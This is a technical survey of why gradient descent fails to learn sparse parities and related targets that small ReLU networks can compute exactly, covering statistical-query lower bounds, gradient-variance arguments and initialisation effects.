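# Functions that small neural networks can compute but gradient descent cannot learn

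## The difference between computing a function and learning it

Programmers choose the general form of a neural network's calculation but leave thousands or billions of numbers in it, called weights, unset. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Gradient descent may never find good weights for a task, even if they exist.

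In extreme cases, a very small network can compute a function exactly, yet gradient descent does not find that network, or any other that beats guessing, in any practical amount of time. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, argue that every theory of why deep learning works has to account for this fact. A theory that implied gradient descent succeeds on all functions would be wrong about functions like parity.

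Expressivity concerns which functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights, while learnability concerns which functions a given training procedure finds from examples within a given budget. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) formally defines expressivity, under the name expressibility, and points out that it requires only that a correct classifier exist in the permitted class, even if nobody can discover it from data.

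### Networks, loss and gradient descent

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total z. A threshold unit outputs 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Threshold units are easier to reason about than ReLUs but harder to train, because their output is flat almost everywhere, so a slight change in a weight usually doesn't change the output.

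Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. The loss on a single example might be the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. The expected loss is the average loss over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Each step applies the rule

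new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is a small number, the learning rate. Take a network with a single weight w that predicts w·x, and a single example with x = 1 and correct answer 1. The loss is (w − 1)². At w = 0 the slope is −2, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.2, then to 0.36, and on towards 1.

Computing the slope over a whole data set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from one random example or a small batch at a time. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compared SGD with gradient descent on the full data set for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. SGD was a poor optimiser, but it reached a given error on new data sooner when computing time was the limit. Both methods choose each step using only the slope at the current weights, which gives little guidance where the loss is nearly flat.

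### Parity, worked by hand

Suppose each input has four bits, x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the hidden subset is bits 1, 3 and 4. The label is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are ones and 0 otherwise, whatever the value of bit 2.

| Input | Bits 1, 3, 4 | Ones among them | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1011 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

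Theorists usually write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1 so that parity becomes a product. For the input 1011, the product of the three hidden bits is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which means "odd".

Flipping any one hidden bit always flips the label, so knowing only some of the hidden bits does not help predict it. If the hidden bits are 1, 3 and 4 and someone guesses only 1 and 3, their prediction is wrong whenever x₄ is 1. That happens on exactly 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so the guess is no more accurate than a coin toss.

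In the general task, called sparse parity or (n, k)-parity, the label depends on k hidden bits out of n. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) choose the k positions at random and give the learner uniformly random n-bit strings with their labels. The learner has to recover the chosen positions. There are 19,600 possible subsets when n = 50 and k = 3, and about 10²⁹ when n = 100 and k = 50.

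### Small networks that compute parity

The parity of two bits is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit cannot compute it. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) lists this as the classic result of its kind. To prove it, suppose a unit with weights u and v and constant b computes XOR. It must output 1 on the inputs 10 and 01, so u + b and v + b are both positive, and their sum u + v + 2b is positive. It must output 0 on 00 and 11, so b and u + v + b are both zero or negative, and their sum, which is also u + v + 2b, cannot be positive.

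Two ReLUs in a hidden layer remove the obstacle. For bits a and b, the expression

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

equals 0, 1 and 0 as the sum a + b runs through 0, 1 and 2. Longer parities follow by stacking. In the four-bit example the network first computes XOR(x₁, x₃) and then takes the XOR of that result with x₄. On the input 1011 this gives XOR(1, 1) = 0 and then XOR(0, 1) = 1, as it should. A parity of k bits needs k − 1 such steps. In a balanced tree, where pairs combine first and then pairs of pairs, they fit into about log₂ k levels. Furman and colleagues use this tree, with n − 1 nodes for the parity of all n bits, in a simplified relative of the neural network whose nodes multiply their inputs.

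Depth is optional, since parity depends only on how many of the hidden bits are ones. Give one threshold unit the job of detecting "at least one", another "at least two", and so on up to k, then add their outputs with alternating signs. For the three hidden bits of the example:

| Ones among hidden bits | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | Output (+ − +) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
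| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ReLUs can do the same. Parity is a zigzag function of the number of 1s among its bits, and each ReLU adds one bend to a straight line. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLUs computes any k-bit parity exactly. (Barak and colleagues put the minimum at k. The extra unit supplies a constant that labels of +1 and −1 require.) The weights need not be enormous, since the square root of the sum of their squares is at most 6k^1.5. A 100-bit parity takes about ten thousand weights, which is tiny by present standards.

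### Finding the hidden bits without gradient descent

Perhaps the examples simply contain too little information? They do not. Write s₁ = 1 if bit 1 belongs to the hidden subset and s₁ = 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other bits. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in the unknowns, in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The four examples in the first table give:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
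- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₃ + s₄ = 0
- s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1

Adding s₃ + s₄ = 0 to s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 gives s₁ = 1. Then s₁ + s₂ = 1 gives s₂ = 0, and s₃ = 1 and s₄ = 1 follow. The hidden bits are 1, 3 and 4.

This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. For n unknowns it takes on the order of n³ elementary operations, around a million when n = 100. Slightly more than n random examples are enough. Any wrong subset disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so each example rules it out with probability one half. After n + 10 examples, the chance that at least one of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong subsets still fits all of them is below one in a thousand.

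If the learner knows that k is small, far fewer examples determine the answer, roughly k log n by the estimate of Barak and colleagues. With n = 50 and k = 3, 25 random examples will almost always rule out all but one of the 19,600 candidates. Elimination cannot use this knowledge directly, because 25 equations do not determine 50 unknowns, but a computer can quickly test all 19,600 candidates. For larger k that search becomes impractical, while elimination remains fast.

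Elimination depends on clean labels, and Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show how fast it degrades without them in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Solving the system means adding many examples together, so their errors accumulate. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of ten labels is right with probability 50.05%. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method solves the noisy problem.

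### Why a network can fail

A trained network may do badly because no setting of its weights computes the function, because the examples do not determine the function, or because training does not find weights that exist and that the examples would justify. Bottou and Bousquet turn this into a sum. The amount by which a trained model falls short of the best possible predictor equals

approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

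Approximation error is how far the best model in the chosen family falls short. Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Optimisation error comes from fitting that sample less well than the family allows.

A single threshold unit trained on XOR has approximation error, but a network with k + 1 ReLUs trained on a k-bit parity does not. Estimation error is still possible, because the n + 10 examples determine the hidden subset only for a learner restricted to parities, and a large network can fit so few labels in many other ways. If experimenters draw fresh random examples at every step, the network has no fixed sample to memorise, and only optimisation error remains.

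*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that a network can fail to learn a function it could compute, even with only about 30 input bits. The task was to compute the parity of a random subset of d input bits, and the network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, several times what the task requires. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time. Thirty bits have only about a billion subsets, so a laptop could try them all, and Gaussian elimination could find the right one from about forty examples.

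An experiment in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) tests more directly whether training can reach the good weights. It starts with a deep network whose hand-set weights already compute parity, adds random noise to those weights, and then trains the network. With a little noise, the error returns to zero. With more, it stays high. So training can recover the solution from nearby weights, but an ordinary random start is too far away. Gradient descent can still learn some parities. Barak and colleagues successfully trained networks to compute the parity of k out of n input bits, with k up to 4 and n up to 30, but learning becomes harder as k grows.

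Bottou and Bousquet treat optimisation error as error caused by stopping early, which more computing time removes at a predictable rate. This depends on their assumption that the loss has a single lowest point. Networks that compute parity do not have such a loss, and training them can take more time than is available.

### Three meanings of "the best predictor"

The word "optimal" can therefore refer to at least three different things.

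The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss of all predictors, however much computation they use. Its loss can still be above zero. For example, if someone flips a tenth of the labels at random, it errs a tenth of the time.

The compute-bounded optimum is the lowest expected loss that any predictor within a fixed size or running time can achieve, regardless of how the predictor is obtained, even if an engineer sets its weights by hand.

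The learnability-bounded optimum is the lowest expected loss that a given training procedure can reach within given limits on examples and steps. Bottou and Bousquet pose essentially this problem when they minimise total error with limits on the number of examples and computing time.

These values can only stay level or get worse in the order given. The compute-bounded optimum is a minimum over some predictors where the Bayes-optimal loss is a minimum over all of them, and a smaller selection cannot contain anything better. Whatever a training run returns is itself a predictor, so if it respects the size limit it cannot beat the best predictor of that size. (The limit has to be the same in both cases. A training run that returns a large network can easily beat the best tiny one.)

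If loss is the share of wrong answers, XOR and parity show how the Bayes-optimal loss, the compute-bounded optimum and the loss reached by training can differ. On XOR, the Bayes-optimal loss is 0, but the compute-bounded optimum for a single threshold unit is 25%, because the unit can get at most three of the four inputs right. On a large noiseless parity of k bits, the Bayes-optimal loss and the compute-bounded optimum for k + 1 hidden units are both 0, but ordinary gradient descent stays near 50%. A different training procedure can lower that 50% without changing either optimum.

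### Efficient learning, and hard classes of functions

Computer scientists count an algorithm as practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. This standard is crude, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. Still, it separates Gaussian elimination, which takes about n³ steps, from a search through all subsets, which takes about 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

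*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) applied this standard to learning, and the framework that grew out of the paper is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns) gives the usual modern definition. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if one algorithm works for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. The user chooses an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the input length n and the size of the function's description. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample.

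Parities pass this test because Gaussian elimination can learn them. Kearns also proved that they fail a stricter test, since no algorithm can learn them efficiently from approximate averages over the data alone. Gradient descent is roughly limited to such averages. Valiant had already suspected, from the existence of good ciphers, that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn. He concluded that if the learnable classes are so narrow, a teacher can convey complicated concepts only by building them up from simpler ones, naming and ordering the intermediate steps as a programmer would.

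The definition has to apply to a class of functions because, as Shoshani and Shamir remark, any single function is trivial to learn with an "algorithm" that ignores the data and returns that function. Similarly, anyone who knows the hidden subset can start the network at the right weights. A hardness result for a class means that every algorithm of a certain type fails on at least one member, which may differ from one algorithm to the next. Furman and colleagues stress that such a result can be weak, since most functions in the class might still be easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a stronger claim by choosing the subset at random, so that an algorithm has to succeed on typical members and cannot have the answer built in. They add that the difficulty disappears when the subset is known in advance. For example, researchers have solved the parity of all the input bits with a suitable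 recurrent network that reads the bits one at a time.

Yet standard networks also struggle to learn the parity of all the bits, which is a single fixed function, and the hardness of the class does not explain why. A claim that a single function is hard to learn must specify the algorithm, the network and the starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir study gradient descent with a little added noise on a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random Gaussian starting weights. They prove that the number of steps needed to learn any particular parity grows exponentially with k.

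## Proofs that gradients reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity

The proofs that gradient descent fails to learn parity compare the gradients that different hidden subsets of the input bits would produce at the same weights. For nearly all subsets, these gradients differ by less than the error in any practical estimate of them. Training therefore follows almost the same path to almost the same network, whichever subset is hidden.

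### Parities are uncorrelated

We write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is a product of bits, and we write E[…] for the average over all 2ⁿ inputs. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product. A parity has correlation 1 with itself because its square is always 1.

Two different parities have correlation exactly 0, so a partly correct guess at the hidden parity predicts no better than a coin toss. For example, the product of x₁x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ is x₁²x₃²x₄ = x₄, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. In general, the bits that two subsets share cancel, leaving the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them, which averages to zero.

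This depends on uniform inputs. If each bit were +1 three quarters of the time, its average would be ½, and two parities whose subsets differ by swapping one bit for another would have correlation ¼.

### How much of the gradient depends on the hidden subset

Let f(x) be the network's output and p(x) the parity of the hidden subset S. The squared loss is E[(f(x) − p(x))²]. Pick one weight, and let g(x) be the rate at which f(x) changes as that weight grows. The slope of the loss is

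2·E[f(x)·g(x)] − 2·E[p(x)·g(x)].

The first term is the same for every hidden subset. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without labels. The slope therefore depends on S only through the correlation c(S) = E[p(x)·g(x)].

For one particular subset c(S) can be large, since g might happen to resemble that parity. But g cannot resemble many parities at once. Suppose there are N candidate subsets, and subtract from g its component along each of their parities:

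r(x) = g(x) − the sum, over all candidates S, of c(S) × (parity of S).

Now multiply out E[r(x)²]. Products of different parities average to zero and squares of parities average to 1, which leaves

E[r(x)²] = E[g(x)²] − the sum of all the c(S)².

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the c(S)² add up to at most E[g(x)²]. This is Bessel's inequality. Dividing by N gives

average of c(S)² ≤ E[g(x)²] / N.

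For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about N = 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets. The typical (root-mean-square) correlation is therefore at most 1/√N ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ times the typical size of g. At most one subset in a hundred can have a correlation ten times this bound or more. The derivation does not depend on the form of f, so the additional slopes in a deeper or wider network obey the same inequality.

An average over M random examples has a sampling error of roughly 1/√M times the spread of the quantity, so detecting a signal of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in one slope takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ examples. Gaussian elimination finds the same subset from about 110 examples, and even 54 are almost always enough to determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes the difference to constraints that individual examples carry and averages can miss. Each example gives an exact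 equation about the hidden subset, and averaging thousands of examples obscures the individual equations.

Rounding can also erase the signal. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a number's size, so it barely preserves a signal of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. With k = 50, the typical signal falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic loses entirely.

### The statistical query model

Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model (1993; full version 1998) extends this argument from slopes to any average over the data. The learner submits a function h(x, y) of an input and its label, and an oracle returns an estimate of the average of h. The learner never sees individual examples. The estimate may be off by up to a tolerance τ, in whatever direction is least helpful to the learner. Goel and colleagues require the mean square of h to be at most 1 for each fixed label, so that the learner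 can't magnify the signal by multiplying h by a large number.

When labels are +1 or −1, every such query reduces to a correlation. Any function of a two-valued label has the form

h(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x),

where a(x) is the average of h(x, 1) and h(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Only the average of y·b(x) depends on the hidden subset, and Bessel's inequality applies to b just as it did to g.

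Now suppose the oracle returns the average of a(x) whenever the tolerance allows. This is the answer the learner would get if the labels were coin flips. It rules out only those subsets whose parity has a correlation with b larger than τ. There are fewer than 1/τ² of these, since otherwise their squared correlations would add up to more than 1. After T queries the learner has ruled out fewer than T/τ² subsets, so to identify one subset among N it needs, up to a constant,

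T/τ² ≥ N.

Barak and colleagues state this bound for sparse parity as T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ), where Ω means "at least a constant times" and k stays fixed as n grows. For n = 100 and k = 10 the trade-off looks like this:

| Tolerance τ | Most subsets one query can rule out | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 1.7 × 10⁵ |

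Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, the number in the middle column. If the learner draws fresh examples for each query, greater precision reduces the number of queries, but the total number of examples is about 1.7 × 10¹³ in every row.

The limit on how many parities one query can test is also close to the best possible. The sum of 10,000 parities, divided by 100, has mean square 1 and correlation 0.01 with each of them, so one query with a tolerance just under 0.01 can test whether the hidden parity is among them. An SQ learner can therefore test parities in batches, but it still has to search through them.

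In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues introduced the SQ dimension, a general measure that also applies to other classes of functions. In its usual modern form, it is the largest number D such that the class contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D. The parities of k bits out of n have zero correlation with one another, so their SQ dimension is at least N, and for parities of any size it is 2ⁿ. Learning a class with a large SQ dimension requires either many queries or a very small tolerance. If the dimension is small, some SQ algorithm can do at least slightly better than guessing. The dimension depends on the input distribution, because correlations do.

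### From queries to training runs

Each slope of the expected loss is an average over the data, so gradient descent on a network with P weights for T steps makes P × T queries. If the computer calculates each slope to within τ, every answer is within the tolerance. But counting each weight separately is wasteful. A network with 10,000 weights that trains for 200,000 steps uses two billion queries. That is enough to satisfy the second row of the table, but it doesn't guarantee that training makes progress.

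Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the whole gradient at once. They fix the weights, draw the target at random from a class of N uncorrelated functions, and ask how much the gradient varies with the draw. Their theorem is

variance of the gradient ≤ G²/N,

where G² is the mean square of g(x), added up over all the weights. For squared loss this is Bessel's inequality applied to each weight and summed. The theorem also covers common classification losses, including the hinge loss, which penalises outputs that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero.

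Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the hinge loss in the experiment where networks stopped beating chance at around 30 input bits. With 2³⁰ possible parities, the typical signal is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the gradient's scale. That is well above 32-bit rounding error, but detecting it would take around a billion examples per gradient, so sampling error is a more likely obstacle than rounding at this size. They add that the failure does not seem to come from poor local minima, the usual explanation when training stalls.

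A small gradient variance at fixed weights does not by itself show that training fails, because the weights change during training. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) closes this gap by following the whole run. It considers an oracle that may return each gradient with an error of up to τ. The oracle returns the average gradient over all possible targets whenever that average is within τ of the true gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, this condition fails for at most a share G²/(Nτ²) of the targets. For all the others, the next weights are the same. The same argument applies at each later step, so after T steps the weights can depend on the target for at most a share TG²/(Nτ²) of the targets.

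In the earlier example with n = 100 and k = 10, setting G = 1 and τ = 0.001 means that each step separates at most 6 in 100 million of the subsets from the rest. After about 8.7 million steps, at least half of the subsets still produce the same final network, which cannot predict all of their parities well.

In this argument, the oracle's errors are chosen to hide the signal, but real rounding errors are not. Two gradients that differ by 10⁻⁷ can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so rounding does not always erase the difference. Shoshani and Shamir count this as one of two weaknesses of the SQ explanation, because the bound does not apply directly to standard gradient descent.

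A more natural version adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every step. If two hidden subsets produce gradients that differ by a δ much smaller than σ, the next weights have nearly the same distribution in both cases, and detecting the difference takes about (σ/δ)² steps. With σ = 0.001 and δ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, this is about 17 million steps, consistent with the third row of the table.

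*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves bounds of both kinds. For parities, gradient descent fails unless the error is exponentially small or the number of steps is exponentially large. The paper includes noise because, in practice, sampling error keeps moving the weights even where the true gradient vanishes, though not towards the answer. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for randomly initialised networks with noisy updates, and for methods such as coordinate descent that change only some of the weights at each step.

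If a class of functions is hard to learn, so is any larger class that contains it. Furman and colleagues use this to show that gradient descent on the full data distribution cannot learn the class of ReLU networks of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps, because that class includes the parities. None of this proves that stochastic gradient descent fails, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out. With very small batches and a specially prepared network, it can learn parities.

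### Waves and Gaussian inputs

Shamir shows that using smoother inputs instead of random bit strings does not remove the problem. Parity is periodic in the number of ones among the hidden bits, since each additional one flips the label, just as it flips the sign of cos(π × count). He therefore studies targets that apply a periodic function to a weighted sum of real-valued inputs. A small ReLU network can compute a zigzag wave of this kind exactly on any bounded range.

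His simplest example has Gaussian inputs, a target cos(2π w\*·x) with an unknown vector w\*, and a learner of exactly the right form, cos(2π w·x), that has only to find w. Since the average of cos(2π v·x) over Gaussian inputs is exp(−2π²|v|²), the squared loss away from w = 0 is almost exactly

1 − exp(−2π²|w − w\*|²) − exp(−2π²|w + w\*|²).

The loss is 0 at the solution, 0.18 at distance 0.1 from it, and only three parts in a billion below the plateau value of 1 at distance 1. The surface has no false minima, since its only critical points are a maximum at w = 0 and the two correct answers, w\* and −w\*. But it is flat almost everywhere, and in many dimensions a random start almost certainly lands on the flat part. Rescaling the tiny gradient to take larger steps does not help unless the learner computes it extremely precisely.

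The general theorem applies to any differentiable model. For Gaussian inputs and a target vector of random direction and length 2r, the variance of the gradient is exponentially small in the smaller of n and r². The periodic target function has to oscillate quickly compared with the spread of the inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that slowly varying functions are hard to learn. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the hardness of rapidly oscillating functions to all polynomial-time algorithms, under cryptographic assumptions.

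High-frequency waves may still seem contrived as a target for a neural network. In 2020 two groups independently found hard targets among plain networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and no noise in the labels. Goel and colleagues build theirs by imitating parity. For two hidden coordinates, four ReLUs suffice:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂).

The function |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| equals twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. At (3, −1), for instance, it is 2 − 4 = −2. Flipping the sign of either coordinate flips the sign of the output, as with parity.

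For k hidden coordinates, the construction uses m = 2ᵏ units, one for each pattern of signs. Two such networks with different hidden coordinates have zero correlation, because Gaussian inputs are symmetric under sign flips. A learner that can only query correlations needs n^Ω(log m) queries, even with a tolerance as small as n^−Ω(log m). If m grows with n, this number of queries exceeds every fixed power of n, though it is still far below exponential.

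For real-valued labels, the result covers only correlational queries, in which the label appears just once, as a multiplier. This restriction is substantial because other queries can find the hidden coordinates. In the four-ReLU example, the squared output tends to be larger when |x₁| is larger, so the average of y²·xᵢ² would reveal those coordinates one at a time. Gradient descent on squared loss never uses such an average, because the gradient of that loss contains y only to the first power. Goel and colleagues cite a known SQ algorithm that uses more general queries to learn a large class of uncorrelated polynomials quickly. When they turn the outputs into probabilities for labels of +1 and −1, their bound covers every statistical query.

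They also trained networks on such targets. In one experiment, the target had 14 inputs and 128 tanh units (smooth S-shaped units), and the trained network had 640 units and 6,000 examples. Training error fell almost to zero while test error stayed high. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 hidden coordinates out of 14, and a network with more weights than examples can also fail on new data by memorising the training examples.

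*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger bound with a different construction. It combines ReLUs with positive and negative output weights into a function of two variables whose simpler correlations all cancel, then hides the two variables in a random plane of the n-dimensional input space. Two random planes are almost perpendicular, so the resulting functions are almost uncorrelated. For m ReLUs, a correlational learner needs either a tolerance of n^−Ω(m), which takes n^Ω(m) examples to achieve, or a number of queries exponential in a power of n. The exponent in the tolerance grows with m, whereas in the earlier bound it grew with log m.

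The cancellation is essential, because if all the output weights are positive, every ReLU pushes the second-order correlations in the same direction, and an algorithm can use them to find the relevant part of the input space. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns any positive sum of ReLUs on Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of units and the inverse of the error. The algorithm needs only correlational queries, so the 2020 bounds rule out a direct extension to mixed signs. The best algorithms known for mixed signs take time exponential in the number of units. If the units have no added constants, it remains open whether an algorithm outside the correlational model could do better.

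### Whether one particular parity is hard

All these bounds concern either a target drawn at random from a large class or the worst target in it, so they do not rule out success on one particular parity. Shoshani and Shamir identify this as the other weakness of the SQ explanation.

For most parities, a symmetry argument shows that any particular subset of the input bits is as hard to learn as a random subset of the same size. If the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, renumbering the input bits doesn't change the training procedure, so its chance of success is the same for every subset of size k. If it fails on a random 10-bit subset of 100 bits, it fails equally on the first ten bits. Abbe and Boix-Adserà used this kind of reasoning in 2022 to prove hardness for particular parities. In 2016, Shamir proved a related result for small ReLU networks using a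 stronger symmetry. If an algorithm is unaffected by invertible linear changes of the input and can learn one such network on every input distribution, then it can learn almost all of them, which would contradict a standard hardness assumption.

The symmetry argument fails when k is close to n because there are too few parities of that size. With 100 bits, there is only one parity of all 100 and only 100 parities of 99. When N = 1, Bessel's inequality does not usefully limit the correlation, so it cannot explain why standard networks struggle with the parity of all the bits.

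Shoshani and Shamir prove that this failure occurs even for a fixed hidden subset by averaging over random weights. Earlier proofs fix the weights and average over subsets instead. For a ReLU unit with input weights w, the gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and the unit's on/off state, which is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. They show that if w is Gaussian, the average squared correlation is below 6·exp(−k/4).

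In the proof, the squared correlation becomes an average over two independent inputs, x and x′. Averaging over w first leaves the probability that a random half-space contains both inputs. This probability depends only on the angle between them and has a power series in x·x′/n. A term of degree j contains products of at most j different bits, so it has zero correlation with a parity of more than j bits. For a parity of k bits, every term of degree below k therefore contributes zero, and the remaining terms are tiny because two random inputs are almost perpendicular.

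Some exceptional weights give a correlation far above the average. If all the entries of w are equal, the unit computes a majority vote, and its correlation with parity is on the order of 1/√k. For the parity of 101 bits, the majority unit's correlation is about 0.04, while the typical value for Gaussian weights is at most about 8 × 10⁻⁶. So the proof also has to show that training does not move the weights into this exceptional region.

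Shoshani and Shamir compare real training with an imaginary version that replaces every gradient smaller than exp(−k/18) with zero. The Gaussian noise in each step makes the two almost impossible to tell apart. In the imaginary version, the weights follow a pure random walk until they reach a point where the gradient is large, and they are very unlikely to reach one within the allowed number of steps.

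This explains the exponential growth in training time, but the constants are loose. For a network just wide enough to compute the parity of all its inputs, trained for 1,000 steps with starting weights and noise that both have standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only from about 1,700 bits upwards. Networks in experiments already fail at around 30 bits.

The theorem also uses the correlation loss, −E[f(x)·p(x)], instead of squared loss. With squared loss, interactions between units could push the weights away from a symmetric distribution, and the proof would fail. Shoshani and Shamir handle squared loss only for a single ReLU. One ReLU cannot compute parity, but for even k ≥ 4 some setting of its weights reduces the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²). Training does not achieve even this small reduction in fewer than exponentially many steps. They conjecture that parities are hard for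 a very broad range of networks, including under SGD, but do not prove this.

The exceptional weights matter in practice. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) set each initial hidden-layer weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability, instead of using Gaussian weights. This makes the parity of all the bits learnable in polynomial time.

The reason is a symmetry in the signs. Consider a hidden unit with weights w, each +1 or −1, and a constant b. Multiplying each input bit by the matching weight leaves the inputs uniform, so the unit's correlation with the parity p is

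E[p(x)·ReLU(w·x + b)] = p(w) × Δ, where Δ = E[p(x)·ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ + b)].

Every unit's correlation therefore has the same size, |Δ|, which is about 1/√n for a suitable b, and its sign depends on the parity of the unit's own weights. If the output weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the correlation loss makes each of them proportional to p(w)·Δ. The network's output is then proportional to Δ times the sum of p(w)·ReLU(w·x + b) over its units. By the same symmetry, with x and w exchanged, the average of each term over random w is p(x)·Δ. With enough units, the sum stays close to its average, so the sign of the output is the correct parity on every input.

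On the order of n⁴ ReLUs are enough to learn the full parity, or n² if their output is capped at 5. For a parity that leaves out a fixed number a of bits, the bound for ordinary ReLUs rises to order n^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉), where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. These results are for training only the output layer, but Abbe and colleagues also prove that SGD on both layers learns the full parity with the hinge loss.

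Gaussian weights break the symmetry because they differ in size. Abbe and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss cannot do better than random guessing in polynomial time on any parity of at least half the bits. Their proof uses gradient alignment, which measures how far the gradient on the true labels differs from the gradient on random labels. When gradient alignment is exponentially small, training on the true labels stays close to training on random ones. Gradient alignment applies to a single target, so unlike the SQ dimension, it can show that the full parity is hard for one distribution of starting weights and easy for another.

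Starting from equal-sized weights with random signs helps only when the parity includes nearly all the input bits. Such weights work well for a function that depends on the count of all the bits, but they carry no information about which bits are in a hidden parity. Abbe and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for parities of k out of n bits. It shows that when both k and n − k grow with n, large-batch SGD with limited gradient precision fails from every starting distribution that is symmetric across input positions, including random signs.

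To test how exact the ±1 weights must be, Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to them. They prove that learning still succeeds if σ is at most a constant divided by n, and that it fails for the correlation loss once σ exceeds some constant. Between those limits they have only experiments. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits, using SGD and the hinge loss. Test accuracy fell as σ rose. There was some learning at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but none at these values when the input size was larger. The network also failed to learn when they set a half, a third or a fifth of the ±1 weights to zero, or when they drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

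## Limits of those proofs for ordinary stochastic gradient descent

The statistical query (SQ) proofs replace each gradient with its average over all inputs plus an error. Either an adversary chooses the error, or the training procedure adds Gaussian noise at every step. In ordinary SGD, the only error is the difference between the gradient on the examples just drawn and the average gradient. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that this difference averages to zero, but its distribution depends on the data, differs between directions and changes during training. The difference can also carry information about the target that an adversary would have hidden.

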